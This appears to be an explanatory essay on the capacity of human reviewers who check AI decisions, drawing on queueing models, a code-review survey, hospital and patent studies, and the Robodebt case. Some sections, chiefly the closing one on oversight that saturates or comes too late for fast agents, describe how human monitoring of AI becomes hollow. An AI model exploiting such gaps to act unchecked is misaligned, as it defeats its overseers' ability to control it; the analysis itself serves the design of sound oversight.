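| Requests per hour | Mean wait by hand | Mean wait with 30-minute repairs | Mean wait with 150-minute repairs |
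|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 12 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 9 | 27 minutes | 11 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 9.5 | 57 minutes | 13 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 11 | no stable value | 20 minutes | 82 minutes |

At six requests an hour, the system with the 150-minute repairs removes a third of the reviewer's work but makes requests wait more than four times as long, because about 15 new requests arrive during each repair. The reviewer could avoid much of the added delay by putting a repair aside whenever a request came in. At the approval desk, five reviewers could keep reviewing requests while the sixth made the repair.

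In the model, a check and the later repair are one continuous job. If they were separate jobs, both AI waits at six requests an hour would be roughly 0.6 minutes shorter, and the wait with 30-minute repairs would fall below the manual wait. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average task from 60 minutes to 51, but waits get longer unless the team would be busy more than 76% of the time without AI.

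### Why congested reviewers check less

Reviewers may not go on checking as carefully when the queue grows. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the probability π that it is wrong, and chooses the checking time r that minimizes

θr + Kπe^(−κr).

Here θ is the loss from the delay that a minute of checking causes for other cases, K is the loss if an error escapes, and κ measures how quickly checking finds errors. In the solution, the reviewer doesn't check a draft if π is below θ/(κK).

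The cost θ of a minute of checking rises with the queue because that minute delays every request behind the draft being checked. It can add up to ten minutes of total waiting when ten requests are in line, and up to 100 when there are 100. Suppose an escaped error costs $90 and each 1.25 minutes of checking halves the risk. If θ is $1, the reviewer checks every draft with a risk above 2%, and spends about four minutes on one with a risk of 20%. If θ is $5, the cutoff rises to 10% and the draft with a 20% risk gets 1.25 minutes, while at $10 that draft isn't checked at all.

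Busy periods often bring harder cases too, so the cutoff can rise just when more drafts are wrong. In one example, a shift toward riskier drafts raises the cutoff from about 11% to 33%.

This prediction assumes that reviewers weigh the tradeoffs rationally, and it isn't based on observations of real reviewers. It also treats K as fixed while the queue grows. At the approval desk, K would rise with the queue because the same reviewers repair the errors and their time becomes more valuable. If repairs take 30 minutes and the draft's risk is above about 6%, even a brief check saves more reviewer time than it takes, so skipping those checks would make the queue longer. Reviewers might still skip them if somebody else made the repairs, or if their manager counted only decisions per day.

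### Screening cases before people see them

AI can also filter work before it reaches the queue. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a process in which AI workers produce outputs such as code or customer replies, an AI judge screens some of them, and people must approve everything before release. Anything the judge or a person rejects goes back to the AI workers to redo.

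The judge can reject a correct output (a false rejection) or let a wrong one through to people (a false acceptance). In one of Lin and Zhang's examples, 30% of outputs are wrong. The judge rejects 10% of the correct outputs and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, it passes 63 of the 70 correct ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so people review 69 outputs instead of 100 and approve 63 instead of 70.

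Whether the judge helps depends on whether reviewers' time or the AI workers' output is scarcer. The judge raises the number of approvals per 100 human reviews from 70 to 91, so the same reviewers can approve 30% more. But it lowers the number of approvals per 100 AI outputs from 70 to 63, because the workers have to redo seven that were already correct.

In the same example, the AI workers can produce 100 outputs an hour, the judges can screen 90, and each person can review 10. (The unit of time is arbitrary.) Lin and Zhang's formulas give the following numbers of approvals per hour.

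| People reviewing | No screening | Everything screened | Best mix | Share screened in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 37 | 37 | 100% |
| 6 | 42 | 55 | 55 | 100% |
| 7 | 49 | 57 | 62 | 92% |
| 8 | 56 | 57 | 65 | 65% |
| 10 | 70 | 57 | 70 | 0% |

With four or six people, human time is the bottleneck and the judges should screen everything. With eight people, the best policy leaves the judges idle part of the time, because the AI workers are fully busy and redoing a correct output takes the place of producing a new one. Ten people can review all 100 outputs themselves, so screening only lowers the total. Even with enough judges to screen everything, the ten people would approve just 63 an hour.

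A shortage of AI workers, not of people, makes screening harmful. If computing is cheap, a desk that is short of reviewers can run more AI workers and keep screening. The exception is when a person has to redo the work, such as a user who must rewrite a rejected request, because false rejections then use up human time outside the desk.

When there are too few judges to screen everything, the outputs they should screen first also depend on whether reviewers or AI workers are scarce. Suppose the judge rejects 15% of correct code and accepts 10% of wrong code, but rejects 5% of correct customer replies and accepts 40% of wrong ones. These error rates come from another of Lin and Zhang's examples, again with 30% of outputs wrong. If reviewers are scarce, the judge should screen code first, because 95% of the code it passes is correct, compared with only 85% of the replies. If AI workers are scarce,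 it should screen replies first, because 16% of the replies it rejects were correct, compared with 28% of the code.

The model assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of being right. In practice, a judge might always reject some unusual but valid kind of request, and no person would ever see it.

Screening the right share isn't enough if the AI workers produce too much. In Lin and Zhang's simulations, the queue for human review kept growing when AI workers started every waiting task as soon as they were free, even with the best share of screening. Queues stayed short under Lin and Zhang's own policy, which also limits how many tasks the workers have in progress.

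### Referring fewer cases when the queue is long

Some systems let the AI decide most cases alone and refer only the risky ones to people. A common rule is a fixed cutoff, for example that a person reviews anything the AI has more than a 5% chance of getting wrong. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, show that the best cutoff depends on the queue. The AI should refer a case only if

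expected cost of the AI's errors ≥ cost of a review + cost of the delay to other cases.

The delay cost rises with the backlog, so the cutoff rises too. If a wrong decision costs $100 and a review costs $4, then with no queue the AI should refer every request that it has at least a 4% chance of getting wrong. When one more referral adds $6 in delay costs, the cutoff is 10%.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for a language model that answers questions or passes them to experts. In a test with 50,000 medical questions, taking the queue into account did not help when the experts could clear each referral before the next question arrived, but it was essential when they were slower and referrals piled up.

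Under a rule like this, whether a person reviews a case depends partly on how busy the reviewers are. That may be acceptable for small purchases, but U.S. Bank also matched its number of alerts to the size of its staff. A desk that uses such a rule should therefore have a person review every case above a set level of risk, however long the queue is.

### When the AI becomes less reliable

An AI system can start making more mistakes when the cases change, for example because users begin sending a new kind of request, and referrals then surge. Suppose agents send 4,000 requests a day and the AI refers 8% of them, or 320, to six reviewers who can decide 360 a day between them. A fault then puts 16% of requests, or 640, above the cutoff for referral, and the backlog grows by 280 a day. If engineers take five working days to fix the AI, 1,400 requests are waiting by then. Once referrals return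 to 320 a day, the reviewers can clear 40 requests a day from the backlog, so they need another 35 working days to finish it.

During a surge, the AI's decisions are riskier, which is a reason to refer more cases to reviewers, but reviewers' time is scarcer, which is a reason to refer fewer. Wang and Rachev prove that the cutoff should fall, so that people see more cases, if the increase in risk outweighs the increase in the cost of delay. This condition is demanding because it must hold even for the cases with the lowest risk scores, where a less reliable AI may add hardly any risk.

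If, on average, reviewers get more cases that are too risky for the AI than they can handle, no cutoff will let them keep up. If all the referrals in the example are too risky for the AI, the reviewers can keep up in the long run only if the AI is faulty on fewer than one day in eight. Otherwise, the desk needs more reviewers or fewer requests, or it has to let the AI decide cases the desk considers too risky.

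The desk also has to notice the fault. As Saketos and colleagues explain, such a system gets evidence of whether the AI was right only from the cases it refers to experts, and only after they have reviewed them. If the AI seems reliable on some kind of case and the system stops referring those cases, no more evidence comes in. Their model assumes that the AI's reliability stays the same, but if it changed, the missing evidence would hide the change. A long queue makes this worse, because reviews come later and a higher cutoff means fewer of them. One remedy is to put a small random sample of the AI's decisions at the front of the queue. At six minutes each, ten a day would take an hour of reviewers' time.

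### What code reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues studied reviewers at a large multinational software company where AI tools are widely available. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads, and analyzed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026 (a 9% response rate).

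Of the 911 people who answered the question, 62% said keeping up with the volume and pace of code to review had been difficult in the past six weeks, and 18% disagreed. Newman and colleagues compared the answers with four measures of how much people used AI for review or saw its comments on changes they were reviewing. None of the four was associated with less difficulty, and developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

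This correlation does not show that AI review fails to help, because people may turn to it when they are already struggling. One interviewee had written a review agent after realizing that reviews could take eight hours a day. Suppose half of all reviewers have heavy loads, and AI lowers the share who struggle from 80% to 70% in that group and from 40% to 30% among the rest. If 95% of the heavily loaded reviewers use AI and 70% of the others do, then 53% of users struggle, compared with 46% of non-users. AI helps both groups in this example, but users still struggle more often than non-users overall because more of them have heavy loads.

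Comparing individuals also misses benefits they share. When one reviewer's AI finds a bug, a colleague who never uses AI may not have to find it either. Comparing firms as they adopt the tools at different times, as Chen and Stratton did for coding agents, would handle both problems better.

The survey is stronger evidence against the idea that AI review alone can end a shortage of reviewers. About 82% of respondents had used it, yet most of those asked still found it hard to keep up. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up had become harder since authors began generating code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. But 68% thought AI had made their own reviews faster. These answers are compatible. If AI cut the time per request from 6 minutes to 5 while requests rose from 400 to 500 a day, the daily work would grow from 2,400 minutes to 2,500.

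Some of the answers fit the models. Of the respondents, 28% found the AI's feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time, which adds to the human minutes per case. Also, 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Bartolucci and Vivo's model would predict this for a congested queue, but reviewers also reported larger changes and more pressure to hurry, which could also explain it. One reviewer said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

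Developers rated having authors run an AI review before requesting a human one as the most helpful AI strategy, and 69% had used or seen it. It works much like Lin and Zhang's judge, except that the author or the author's agent does the rework before the change enters the queue. Newman and colleagues collected opinions about what helps and did not measure whether the strategy reduced reviewers' work.

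### Running a trial

The approval desk could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning requests to the AI route or the manual route, so that difficult requests would be about equally common on both. The desk would then add up the human minutes spent on each request, including repairs made weeks later.

When repairs are rare and long, it takes more requests to measure this average accurately. If one request in 20 needs a 30-minute repair, a trial with 200 AI-assisted requests would measure the average to within about 0.9 minutes. If one in 100 needs a 150-minute repair, the margin of error would be about two minutes, too wide to distinguish an average of 4 minutes per request from the desk's limit of 5.4. With 2,000 requests, the margin would shrink to about 0.7 minutes. If half of each day's requests took the AI route, the desk would reach 2,000 in ten working days, but it would still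 have to wait for the last errors to be discovered.

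## What goes wrong when a backlog is misdiagnosed

Australia's Department of Human Services had more welfare cases than its staff could check, and it responded by removing the staff from most of the checking. It ran a pilot in 2015 before automating the checks, but launched the full program, which became known as Robodebt, without properly evaluating the results. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of the report by the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that later examined the program.

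### The backlog behind Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit falls as their earnings rise. The department compared these reports with the annual pay that employers had reported to the tax office. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, puts the number of discrepancies at roughly 300,000 a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk and left the others because of the cost. Utilization was therefore

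ρ = 300,000 / 20,000 = 15.

At that rate, 280,000 cases a year go unexamined, or 840,000 in three years. The department counted 866,857 for the three years from July 2010. It could count them only because it began storing its matches in 2010–11, so the backlog partly reflects a change in record-keeping.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes officials' emails about the problem. One from October 2014 mentions the "large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". Another gives 260,000 discrepancies for the latest year and capacity for about 30,000, so utilization was still 8.7. The officials were also looking for savings, and a draft for ministers estimated that reviewing the stored cases would bring in A$1.2 billion.

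The staff union blamed budget cuts for the shift to automation, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry. The Canberra Times' *DHS resists calls to restore staff to robo debt program* reports that a department manager denied that staff had been cut in the area. Either way, the department had far fewer staff than it would have needed to check every discrepancy.

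In July 2015 staff stopped asking employers for pay records and wrote to recipients instead. If they got no adequate answer, they calculated a debt from the tax office's annual income figure. Software took over most of this work in September 2016. The department planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, about 39 times the previous number.

### Did the cases have a deadline?

Any actual overpayments were up to five years old. In an email, one official tied the clean-up to a new payroll reporting system due in 2016 but mentioned no harm from finishing later.

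The closest thing to a real deadline was an effective six-year limit on recovery proceedings, which a 2016 law repealed and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring. If the six years ran from the overpayment, the oldest debts would have begun to lapse in July 2016. Reviewers can easily meet a deadline of several years for work that takes hours.

Delay did destroy evidence. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed by the time anyone asked. That was a reason to check recent cases first and perhaps to drop the old ones, but it did not justify making recipients prove what they had earned five years earlier.

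We can estimate the cost of checking more cases by hand from a later exercise in which Services Australia, the department's successor, timed staff as they investigated and recalculated old debts. The average time ranged from about 1.5 to 4.5 hours, depending on the kind of case, without any contact with employers. Suppose a staff member costs A$100,000 a year and works 1,400 usable hours in that time.

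| | At 1.5 hours per case | At 4.5 hours per case |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff to check 280,000 more cases a year | 300 | 900 |
| Cost per year | A$30 million | A$90 million |
| One-time cost of checking the 866,857 stored cases | A$93 million | A$279 million |

Even if contacting employers doubled the work, checking all the stored cases would have cost at most A$557 million, less than half of the expected A$1.2 billion. But the department had overestimated the number and size of the debts. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the 20,000 files checked each year had probably already yielded most of the money.

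The department would have done better to hire some staff, work down the risk ranking until the average recovery no longer covered the cost of a 4.5-hour check (about A$320), and then drop the remaining cases. It had too few staff for the cases worth checking, but handling the others quickly was only a preference.

Manual checks would also have needed review. When Services Australia examined 506 of its staff's recalculations, it found that only 62% were correct. It attributed the errors to the complexity of calculating debts over long periods.

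### The legal flaw and the missing reviewer

The program's legal flaw was income averaging. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Dividing that by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the calculation shows an overpayment of

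13 × (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$5,850,

although she owes nothing. The program could add a 10% penalty.

The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In November 2014, officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not comply with the law. In-house lawyers raised a similar concern in December. But the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while preparing the proposal and another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

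It is tempting to blame all of this on automation, but staff were already using averaging before the software took over.

| Period | Who made the decision | Evidence of income | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | staff | payslips or employers' records, with averaging as a last resort | about 20,000 a year |
| From July 2015 | staff | averaged tax data if the recipient gave no adequate answer | 100,000 in about a year |
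| From September 2016 | mostly software | the same | up to 20,000 a week |

In the second period, every case had a human reviewer, and the reviewers still raised debts that the law did not support. Adding a human reviewer to the automated system would not have helped if that person had to follow the same rule. In 2017 the department restored some human help by sending more complex and disputed cases to staff and putting a helpline number in its letters. But it kept averaging income until November 2019, when the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

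The missing reviewers made the harm much larger. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the online program carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017. Under the old process, staff would have needed 11 years to do that many, at 20,000 a year. Applying the rule at that pace would still have been unlawful, but it would have affected far fewer people before a court stopped it.

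Removing reviewers also removed the step that produced good evidence. The Parliament of Australia reports that in 2009–10, when staff still asked recipients and employers for records, about a quarter of the discrepancies involved no overpayment. In the 2015 pilot, only 40% of people contacted the department after its first letter. The Royal Commission concluded from those results that 60% of reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of the people in the online program.

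One woman whose complaint Glenn investigated had worked irregular hours for several employers. The program calculated that she owed A$4,386.09, and a debt collector demanded immediate payment. After she sent in payslips, a person recalculated the debt as A$507.55. By then she had told the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts.

Even with a lawful way of calculating income, the software would have made mistakes. It sometimes counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms, and it sent letters to addresses that were years out of date. Staff might have caught some of these errors, but the excerpts describe officers who were not allowed to check results against evidence people had already provided.

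Some of the work also moved to phone calls and enquiries. One man spent about 97 minutes on the phone, over three calls, trying to understand a debt of A$92.28, which the department then canceled. The department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries. Counting these hours as part of each review would have shown that the program saved less labor than its managers thought.

Managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. By early 2017 newspapers had reported many cases of wrong debts, but about 81% of the program's reviews came after that. Officials had misled Glenn's office, and in April 2017 he concluded that the debts were accurate given the information available. Ministers cited this conclusion in the program's defense. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.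 Some people whom the program had accused of owing money died by suicide.

### When reviewers stay but hurry

An agency can lose much of the value of human review without removing any reviewers, because people work differently when cases pile up. *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* (KC and Terwiesch, 2009) measured this in hospitals. When the workload rose by 20%, the staff who move patients around the building finished each trip 30 seconds sooner. In heart and chest surgery, a 10% rise in workload shortened patients' stays by two days.

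The extra speed did not last. After long periods of heavy load, surgical patients stayed longer, and a 10% increase in this "overwork" was associated with a 2% increase in the likelihood of death. The study is observational, so something else about busy periods could explain part of this. If the finding is right, a team cannot sustain the number of cases it finishes in a busy fortnight, and a manager who plans around that number will have too few people.

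*An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* (2012) examined how hurrying affects later work. Patients were more likely to be discharged from the unit early when it was full, and those discharged early were more likely to return. Discharging less severely ill patients early still freed up beds overall, but when the sickest patients were discharged early, their readmissions reduced the capacity available at the busiest times.

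Reviewers mostly say yes or no, so patent examiners are a closer comparison than doctors. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied US examiners in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* Examiners get less time per application when they are promoted. After promotions they examined applications less thoroughly and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Approving is often the quickest way to finish a case, since a refusal usually needs reasons.

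Despite these findings, a drop in review time isn't always a sign of overload. In Awan's study of 669 developers, reviews became faster and less detailed even in the comparison group without AI agents. Of the 11 measures, the only large change associated with agents was that descriptions of code changes became 77% longer. If the longer descriptions are also clearer, they might help a careful reviewer finish sooner.

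Awan's comparison makes it unlikely that agents in a team's own repository caused the change in reviews, but it can't rule out overload. If workloads rose in both groups, the effect on reviews would cancel out. Testing for overload would require comparing the same reviewers in busy and quiet weeks.

### Signs of hidden overload

If the approval desk's six reviewers keep up with all 400 daily requests, they must be averaging at most 5.4 minutes per request instead of 6. Unless someone has improved the form or the tools, the lack of a backlog is a reason to examine the reviews more closely.

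| Sign | Possible harmless cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case falls | easier cases or better tools | compare the same reviewer on the same kind of case in busy and quiet hours |
| Nearly every case gets approved | good requests | have a second reviewer decide a random sample without seeing the first decision |
| Decisions cluster just before a target | reviewers take the most urgent cases first | count decisions in each minute before and after the target, then recheck some from each side |
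| Closed cases come back | users change their plans | follow each case number for 30 days after its first closure |
| Planted errors get through | the planted errors are unusually hard | plant the same kinds in busy and quiet hours |

An approval rate of 99% may be right if almost all the requests are good. But suppose a second reviewer rechecks 200 approved requests and would have refused ten of them, or 5%. At that rate, for every 1,000 requests, the desk refuses ten and wrongly approves about 50. Even if all ten refusals are correct, reviewers catch only about one bad request in six.

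Clustering is easy to see in a log, but it does not show that the late decisions are worse. The same was true when drug approvals bunched before deadlines.

Reopened cases can make a desk look more productive while it is getting less done. If reviewers cut their time from 6 minutes to 5, but one request in five comes back and takes another 6 minutes, the average request needs

5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2 minutes.

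When reviewers hurry, the desk records about 418 closures a day instead of 360, and a manager who counts closures would praise them for it. But the desk permanently settles only 348 requests a day.

Planted errors are the most direct test, because the manager knows the right answer. The desk could insert 20 payment requests with a wrong account number, after making sure that no money would move if a reviewer approved them. This takes about two hours of reviewers' time. If reviewers catch all 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, so the test has to continue for some weeks to give a useful estimate. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not which requests are tests, and managers should use the results to judge the workload before judging individuals. In a model where reviewers check less as the queue grows, they would catch most planted errors on quiet days and miss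 more on busy ones.

### Approving what has already happened

The opposite mistake is to hire reviewers for decisions that people can't make in time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists concerns about groups of AI agents, including oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene. Such oversight could fail because there are too many cases or because each case is over too quickly, and only the first problem calls for more reviewers.

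Suppose an agent buys foreign currency for a company at prices valid for two seconds, and nobody can reverse a purchase. It makes 400 purchases a day, and four of them are mistakes that cost $500 each. The company hires eight reviewers, at $267 a day each, to approve every purchase. Each purchase waits an average of 2.4 minutes for a reviewer and takes 6 minutes to review, so the average decision comes 8.4 minutes after the price appears. The price has expired by then, so the agent has to buy before the reviewer decides.

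| | Staff per day | Losses per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Eight reviewers | $2,136 | $2,000 | $4,136 |
| Sixteen reviewers | $4,272 | $2,000 | $6,272 |
| One reviewer and preset limits | $267 | $1,000 | $1,267 |

In the last row, one person sets limits on the size and price of purchases, and software blocks anything outside them. In this example, the limits are assumed to prevent half of the mistakes. They would also block some good purchases, so the company should weigh the lost profit against the $1,000 it saves. The same person could improve the limits by checking a sample of completed purchases. Reviewing all 400 would find more mistakes, but most of the benefit would come from the first few dozen of each kind.

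The eight reviewers' records would look excellent. They would answer every case within minutes and approve nearly all of them, since refusing a completed purchase changes nothing. A high approval rate could lead a manager to suspect overload and hire more people, which would make the mistake more expensive. The manager can avoid this by comparing the time each action took effect with the time the reviewer decided. If the action usually came first, extra staff cannot prevent the harm, though they may still be useful where someone can undo it.

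The wages may be the smaller cost. If the company's directors believe that a person approves every purchase, they may let the agent make larger ones. Even with all eight reviewers still working, if the average mistake grew from $500 to $5,000, losses would rise to $20,000 a day.
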